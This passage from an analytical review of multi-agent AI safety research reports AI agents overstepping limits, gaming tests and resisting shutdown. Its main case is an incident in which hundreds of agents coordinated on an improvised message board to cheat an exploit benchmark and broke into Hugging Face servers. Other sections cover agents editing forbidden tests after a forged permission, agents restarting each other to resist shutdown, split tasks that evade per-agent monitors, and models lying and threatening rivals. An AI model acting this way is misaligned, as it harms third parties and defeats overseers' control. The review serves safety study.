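| Overcooked: output compared with no prediction | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.67 |

Prediction helped when the agents had to divide targets, even though the predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent when the agents had to share a target. Seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't improve the predictions. Random guessing would be right about 31 percent of the time on average if no step were wasted, because six, four and then two targets would remain in the steps after the first.

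An agent can mispredict a copy of itself because the copy reasons in the same way. Suppose targets A and B remain, and each agent predicts that the other will take A. Both then choose B, so both predictions are wrong and neither agent gets anything. If they revise their beliefs in the same way, they may both choose A next and fail again.

Agents that choose independently with identical probabilities can't avoid some collisions. If each of them picks target k with probability p_k, they pick different targets with probability

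1 − Σ p_k²

With K targets, the chance that they choose different ones is at most 1 − 1/K, which they reach by choosing every target equally often. With eight targets it is at most 7/8, and the chance of getting through all four pairs without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 percent. But the task allows ten steps, and two agents choosing at random among the remaining targets would finish within that limit about 98 percent of the time, so the predicting agents did worse than chance on this task. If the agents had to choose the same target, however, two agents choosing at random among eight would agree only one time in eight.

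Theory of scene relies on labels to distinguish otherwise identical agents. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents the same description and removed all randomness from their choices, the agents' success at dividing targets fell to 0.7 percent, compared with 100 percent when they were labeled "leader" and "follower". The method therefore resembles a traffic rule about who goes first, and its success is better evidence that shared rules work than that agents can judge one another.

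Theory of scene also suits tasks in which all agents want the same result and see the same scene. In the target tasks, an agent gains nothing by ignoring the division, but a driver who gains by overtaking may know whose turn it is and pull out anyway. Prediction was more useful in Overcooked, where it raised output by 41 percent. One prediction method that keeps several hypotheses about its partner raised output by 49 percent, fairly close to theory of scene's 67 percent.

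Predicting everyone also becomes impractical in a large group. In GovSim with 100 agents, that method tried to predict an average of 92 of the 99 others. In 48 percent of its decisions, the answer grew too long or the program couldn't read it, so the agent used a default move.

### When a forecast does harm of its own

An agent's mistaken forecast about another agent can lead to the behavior it predicts. Suppose two hunters in the ordinary stag hunt would both hunt stag with a reliable partner, but each thinks the other is only 70 percent reliable, which is below the 75 percent needed to make hunting stag worthwhile. Both hunt hares, so each now has evidence for its forecast, even though the forecast was wrong about what the other wanted.

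Yuan and colleagues describe a similar effect in GovSim. An agent that expects the others to take too much has a reason to harvest first, and the resource collapses. But the forecast can't be the whole cause of the collapse, because agents that made no predictions lost the resource even sooner on average.

Fear of others may also lead agents to attack first. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a language model repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. The best outcome for an agent was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, worst, being attacked while peaceful. A single round with this ranking is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. The game ended after the first attack, which Chupilkin counted as a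 war. He ran 80 games under each condition, 20 with each of four models.

| Condition | Games ending in war | Wars with only one attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 48% |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 22% |
| Two agents told that there are ten rounds | 100% | 35% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% | 79% |

In the first condition, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before either agent had seen the other do anything. GPT-5 justified one such attack by noting that it avoided the worst outcome, which is the reasoning behind a security strategy. In 25 of the wars the other agent did nothing, so an attacker that feared an attack in that round was mistaken.

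Agents might attack out of fear, but they might also attack because it gives them the better outcome in a single round, even against an opponent that is certain to be peaceful. The agents' written reasoning can't establish which motive they had. Chupilkin acknowledges that it is generated text and may not reveal why they acted. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how language models predict opponents, likewise cautions that a prediction a model states before making a choice may not have caused that choice.

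The results also depended heavily on the model. Copies of Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked each other in the first condition, while 96.3 percent of GPT-5's games across all four conditions ended in war. An agent that knows only that its opponent is a language model therefore knows very little about what that opponent will do.

Trusting other agents too much can also lead to bad results. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by the others. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent of what perfect play would achieve, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent, even though sending information carried no penalty and all the agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. An agent that made the obvious forecast, that everyone would share, would have been wrong. Across eight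 models, general capability didn't predict how well the groups did.

To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95 percent, which shows it could do the rest of the task. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15 percent, which the researchers attribute to withheld or delayed information.

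That interpretation is less convincing for o3-mini. It answered 95 percent of requests in ordinary play, yet its score fell to 17 percent when the system made the requests automatically. Something about the automatic requests, perhaps their number, may have caused part of the fall. Even so, o3 answered only 60 percent of requests in ordinary play and GPT-5-mini only 45 percent. An agent's instructions are thus a poor guide to whether it will help, and its record of answering earlier requests would be a better one.

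### From copies to mixed groups

Most of these tests used copies of one model, but agents on a road or in a market will often come from different developers. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built on the same underlying model may reason about one another more easily. Yuan and colleagues' results support this when agents have to make the same choice, but suggest the opposite when they have to make different choices. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar pattern in other games.

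Even copies agreed less reliably than the main results suggest. When Yuan and colleagues showed the two agents the same targets in different orders, the predicting agents' success at sharing targets fell from 87 percent to zero, while their success at dividing targets rose from 73 to 92 percent. The copies had apparently been choosing the same target because both favoured the same position in the same list. Two cars that approach a junction from different directions won't have this advantage, even if they run the same program.

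Pairing different models helped in some cases. The predicting agent's average success on the target tasks rose from 71 to 84 percent when its partner was built on a capable model from another family, but it was 66 percent with a weaker partner from the same family. Using a different model therefore isn't enough to make a partner predictable.

Prediction can also help when only one agent does it. When two agents had to divide targets, they succeeded 41 percent of the time if neither predicted and 73 percent if both did. When only one predicted, they succeeded 97 percent of the time with one assignment of the labels and 74 percent with the labels swapped.

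Testing a model only with copies of itself can also hide how much one different agent changes a group. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a four-model tournament that included the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. But when any of them played the smallest model, which usually defected, both ended up defecting. Defecting was the right response to that partner, so the larger models hadn't necessarily misjudged it, but anyone who had tested them only with copies would have wrongly expected them to cooperate.

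A team that mixes different models doesn't always do badly. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, by adding one stronger model to teams of a weaker one. Teams of only the stronger model averaged 14.9 points, teams of only the weaker one averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It comes from one pair of models playing a game in which they shared a goal.

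Training against one opponent can also teach an agent that opponent's habits without teaching it to judge unfamiliar opponents. *Beyond Successful Play* trained a model for a hiding-and-seeking game against an artificial opponent that models how other agents learn. Against GPT-5.4, one version of the trained model got a payoff of 1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider. Larger models and more reasoning effort didn't consistently raise payoffs.

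More varied training can help. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a varied set of opponents. The agents learned to identify an opponent during play and respond to it, and they came to cooperate with one another. Agents trained against only one other learning agent ended up defecting. But the ability to identify opponents also let agents exploit them, and agents trained against an opponent that adapted to them learned to extort it. Two extorting agents eventually pressured each other into cooperating, but an opponent that could only adapt had no comparable way to apply pressure.

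## Whether safe individuals make a safe group

Developers usually test an agent alone or with copies of itself, and release it if its record is good enough. This makes a group safe only if agents that behave well individually also behave well as a group. That depends on how likely they are to go wrong together, and on whether a group can do harm when no member does anything that looks wrong.

### Failures that come together

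Suppose a company runs n agents, each agent fails with probability f, and the failures of any two have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's failure gives no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. On average, nf agents fail whatever r is. The variance of the number that fail is

nf(1 − f)(1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose each of n agents fails with probability f, and the failures of any two agents have correlation r. Each agent adds f(1 − f) to the variance of the number of failures, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds rf(1 − f). If 30 agents each fail 5 percent of the time, an average of 1.5 fail, but the spread around that average depends heavily on r.

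| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number that fail | Independent agents that would be equally steady |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 1 |

When the correlation between agents' failures is 0.5, the share that fails varies as much in a group of 30 as it would in a group of two independent agents. Adding more agents hardly reduces this variation, because the standard deviation of the share never falls below 15 percentage points.

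A shared signal can produce such a correlation. Suppose that on half of occasions the 30 agents rely on the same signal and all succeed or all fail, while on the other half they fail independently. The failures of any two agents then have a correlation of 0.5, and all 30 agents fail together on one occasion in 40. If the agents always failed independently, ten or more would fail together only about once in 860,000 occasions.

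The same correlation also raises the share of occasions with no failures, from 21 percent if the agents are independent to 58 percent with the shared signal. A tester who runs each group once is therefore more likely to see no failures in the more dangerous group.

Correlation between agents' mistakes also makes a second agent less effective at checking the first one's work. If each agent misses 5 percent of errors, one error in 400 gets past both when their misses are independent, and about one in 38 does when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

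Many methods for dealing with other agents don't account for this problem. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent randomises independently of the others, and the risk-averse equilibrium of Slumbers and colleagues keeps that assumption. If an agent lost one unit for each of these 30 failures and penalised variance, it would set its penalty too low by a factor of 15.5 if it assumed they were independent. The worst-case method of Lanzetti and colleagues handles this problem better because it allows for coordinated departures.

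### Agents that have the same idea

Anthropic calls individual AI agents "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where people would act differently. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a shared computer game at the same moment. Each chose a name for its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two agents picked at random had the same branch name was therefore at least 35 percent.

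The pattern recurred in other tasks. Several agents in different runs of a writing workshop gave their first story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

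The flood of job requests described earlier had the same cause. Sending requests constantly might have given one agent an advantage over its neighbours, but the others did the same. A test of a single agent would have shown it to be persistent but harmless.

The agents in these examples made similar choices, but the examples don't provide a value of r for dangerous mistakes. Anthropic reports no comparison with a group of people given the same instructions. It expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on its models. But it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

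Some collisions of this kind are easy to prevent. A random number at the end of each branch name would have kept the 18 agents from using the same name, and a random wait between requests would have shortened the queue. It is harder to prevent many copies from sharing a mistaken belief.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't provide a way in. According to OpenAI's technical report on what followed, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

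*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched and meant to keep isolated from one another. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, and spent six days at OpenAI. Some agents that were stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used to download software. On 8 July, one agent used that service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

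The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks without solving them. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scoring program would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to get past it. They shared this mistaken belief along with their findings, and pooling their work didn't correct it.

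The agents' search for clues about the scoring led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read private files there, and most of the others on the board stopped what they were doing and joined in. Before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents had run their own code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

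The agents' written reasoning shows how much other agents mattered to them. "We've found other agents!" wrote one on discovering the board. Another decided that the agents posting there were a collective. A third, quoted by Anderson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, justified continuing the attack with "peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

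The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and traced work that nine of them had received back to it. Some agents recruited others that had little working time left, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might help hundreds of other agents.

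### How many agents took part

Reports of the incident give several different numbers, mostly because they count different things.

| What the number counts | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| Launched by OpenAI in these tests | tens of thousands |
| Used the main message board, 8 to 13 July | about 1,200 |
| Took part in the attack | about 700 |
| Had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began | 533 |
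| Members of that last group that joined the attack | over 90 percent |

About 58 percent of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board joined the attack. This is well below 90 percent because some of the 1,200 had stopped running before the attack began. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that "thousands" of agents collaborated on the board. The investigators' data don't support that figure, though "thousands" would be too low for the number of agents launched. OpenAI's technical report doesn't give the number of agents that attacked, but the company confirmed the investigators' count, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

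If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6 percent used the board and 3.5 percent joined the attack. Someone who had watched a few dozen random agents could easily have concluded that nearly all were behaving well. But nearly all the agents already on the board joined the attack.

### Why so many joined

The agents on the board were not a random sample, so the rate of over 90 percent may not mean that peers corrupted one another. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, and OpenAI's figures fit this. The unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that were already looking for a way around the rules may have needed little persuasion.

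Participation rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files. By then more peers were taking part, but the attack had also become much more promising, which would have given even an agent not influenced by its peers a new reason to join. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to give the same discovery to agents working alone and see how many used it.

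Training also played a part. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to improvised channels, which agents had been using during training since May. The internal research model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents was in training during that period. In one of its training runs, the overall rate of improper communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Every copy of the model brought the same habit into the test, so the hundreds of seemingly separate decisions to join were partly the result of the same training.

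OpenAI had also switched off protections that its customers' agents have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards", because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous computer attacks, without the usual instructions to stay within bounds, and without a second model to review their riskier actions. When OpenAI later ran its review system on records from the incident, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often such groups would form among agents in ordinary use.

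People at OpenAI had warnings, however. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents that were using the same software service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, the company replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day because they had the same habits and the same impossible tasks as the earlier agents.

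The investigators' account of the agents' motives is less certain than the fact of the attack. There were about 1,300 very long records, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had also powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents, which made it a correlated checker. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case it failed to point out that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive.

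OpenAI's models are not the only ones to have found one another this way. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

### Experiments with peers and shared memory

Controlled experiments can change what an agent knows about its peers while keeping everything else the same. Ivy Zhang did this in *The Troy Moment* (2026) with seven software repair tasks, each containing a real fault and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agents were told not to change the test. Some learned that another agent had changed it and gone unpunished, and some learned that another agent's change had been blocked. Others received a forged message giving them permission to change it.

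The runs tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No agent changed the test in the 104 runs with news of a peer's behaviour, but agents changed it in three of the 52 runs with the forged permission. Two of the three were among seven runs of GPT-5.6 Sol with a full set of editing tools. The third was among five runs of Gemini, which undid its change on the next turn. The agents were therefore more vulnerable to a false claim of authority than to a bad example.

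The experiment made resistance easier than it was at Hugging Face, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. In 74 of the 104 runs with a peer, the instructions told the agent never to treat a peer's behaviour as permission. The other 30 runs produced no violations, but that could still happen if the true rate were nearly 10 percent, which would mean up to 2,000 violations among 20,000 agents. Zhang's agents also read about one act by one absent peer, whereas those on the message board had hundreds of active colleagues offering them tools and assignments.

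Zhang also placed agents in teams of three with a shared message board, without planting any messages. Team members usually checked a colleague's claim before acting on it. Teams of three different models recognised the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Shared blind spots among the copies could explain this difference, but a gap of five runs could also be due to chance.

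An agent does not even have to know that it has peers. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a store for saving notes. Two of the agents each had half of the same problem. For example, one had to add up the digits of 861298 and the other those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two totals, 34 × 39 = 1,326. Neither had the other's number. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it.

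In November 2026, the researchers compared this shared store with private ones. With the shared store, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 trials, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher ran the experiment on separately written software. With private stores, no pair succeeded in either version. Each agent saw the same instructions and tools whether its store was shared or private, so no one could have predicted from testing one agent alone which groups would pool their results.

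An ordinary sentence in the instructions, telling agents to check their workspace again before submitting an answer, also made a large difference. With it, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in 50 of 50 trials. Without it, they did so in one of 50, in both versions of the experiment. They still looked at the store when they started, but it was empty then, and they rarely looked again. A designer who added the sentence to make agents more careful would also have given them a way to communicate.

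In the original version of the experiment, the rate varied widely between models and did not follow their general ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 read other agents' entries in all 40 usable trials, while the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 did so in two of 50. The results also depended on the wording. When the second researcher wrote new tasks and instructions, both GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in 13 of 50 trials, compared with 48 of 50 with the original wording. Differences in the settings may explain part of the fall.

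Reading an entry is weaker evidence of cooperation than posting a request for help. In one trial, two agents working on unrelated sums saved their answers under the same name by chance. One read the other's 77, judged it incorrect and submitted its own 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues counted this as information passing between agents, but they did not measure whether any agent meant to communicate. No agent in the experiment broke a rule. The experiment shows how easily agents can become connected, and the Hugging Face incident shows what connected agents may do if they are also inclined to cheat.

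### Properties that a group doesn't inherit

A safety property is compositional if a group has it whenever every member does. Anderson argues that many important properties aren't compositional. A group may lack a virtue that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has.

One such virtue is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. Suppose, for example, that three agents keep a website running. Each stops at once when its operator tells it to, but each also has instructions to restart any of the others that goes offline. An operator who turns them off one at a time can't shut down the group, because the two still running restart the third.

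The operator can still succeed by stopping all three at the same moment, but this gets harder as the group grows. If each order to stop has an independent 99 percent chance of arriving in time, all three agents stop 97 percent of the time and 30 agents stop 74 percent of the time. With 1,200 agents, the chance that they all stop is about six in a million.

Confidentiality can fail in a similar way. A company might let one agent read customer records and another send messages outside the company, but let neither do both, so neither can leak a record alone. If the first writes a summary of a record in a shared folder and the second includes it in a newsletter, they have leaked the information together, perhaps without either knowing it was private.

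People can exploit this deliberately. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had used its model Claude for espionage. One copy of Claude divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, and other copies carried them out. Anderson, Makins and colleagues have since reported that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against attacks divided in this way. A monitor has to see the tasks together to recognise the attack.

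Groups can also do things that a single agent can't. The agents on OpenAI's message board ran experiments that crashed the agent carrying them out, while the others kept the results. An agent working alone could not have learned anything that way, however capable it was. But a group doesn't always achieve more for its size than agents working separately. When Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws, they found 266, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as much computation and searched more of the code. In the parts that both searched, they found roughly as many flaws for the same amount of computation.

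There is some evidence that working in an organisation changes how ethically a model behaves. Anderson cites *AI organizations are more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), where Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than the same model working alone. Testing the model alone would therefore have given too favourable a picture of how the organisations behaved.

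Groups may also correct their members. Zhang describes a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues of large groups of research agents. Some agents' ways of cheating spread through shared systems, but other agents independently began to report cheating and enforce rules. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whom Anderson also cites, studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce at present. Anderson suspects this may be partly because the ideas that would really spread are hard to simulate.

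### How much better individuals would help

Some safety properties carry over from members to the group. If no agent breaks into another company's computers, the group never does either, because some agent would have to do it. This kind of rule works if an agent can recognise the forbidden act in its own part of the work, but not if the harm adds up across agents, as with the load on a shared queue, or comes from a combination of parts that each look innocent.

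By this test, the Hugging Face attack is a weaker example of safe agents forming an unsafe group than the flooded queue. No single request to the queue was wrong, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task, and the attack would not have happened if each had refused. Some of the conduct also began with agents acting alone. In May, before any board existed, an agent in training tried to get round OpenAI's controls by itself when it could not reach a file it needed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar probing, which taught agents to do it more.

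OpenAI's later tests also support making individual agents safer. When a model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers use, its tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. The company calls the experiments preliminary.

A very large group can turn a small individual risk into a likely event. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of starting an attack, about 200 will do so. If better instructions cut that chance a hundredfold, the average falls to two, but there is still an 86 percent chance that at least one agent will attack.

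Whether the attack then spreads depends on how many followers each attacker gains. If each gains half a follower on average, an attack that starts with one agent ends with about two. If each gains more than one, the attack can spread through the whole group. Suppose 500 agents read the attacker's message and each has a 0.9 percent chance of joining, a hundredth of the rate seen on OpenAI's board. The attacker gains an average of 4.5 followers, whose own messages draw in more. If only 50 agents can read the message, the average is 0.45 and the attack usually dies out. In this example, containing the attack requires both agents that are less likely to join and a smaller audience.

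Improving individual agents can also create new problems between them. According to Anderson, when Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, the model began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulation where agents compete to make money. These behaviours disappeared after Anthropic removed the training from a later model. Conversely, training agents to cooperate could make them too ready to help one another, as the agents on OpenAI's board were. In Anthropic's game-building test, conflicts left much of the older models' work unused. Some newer models avoided these conflicts, mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together.

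The disagreement is partly about what counts as a safe individual. An agent that behaves well alone may not behave well when hundreds of other agents ask for its help, and developers mostly test agents alone. Anderson found few tests of group behaviour in the documents that developers publish with new models. If "safe" also means refusing a peer's improper request, leaving another agent switched off and using no more than a fair share of a queue, safe individuals would make a much safer group. A developer can add some of these rules in a sentence, as Zhang did by telling agents never to treat a peer's behaviour as permission. But Zhang's teams had only three members, so it is unclear whether hundreds of agents would still follow such an instruction after working together for days.
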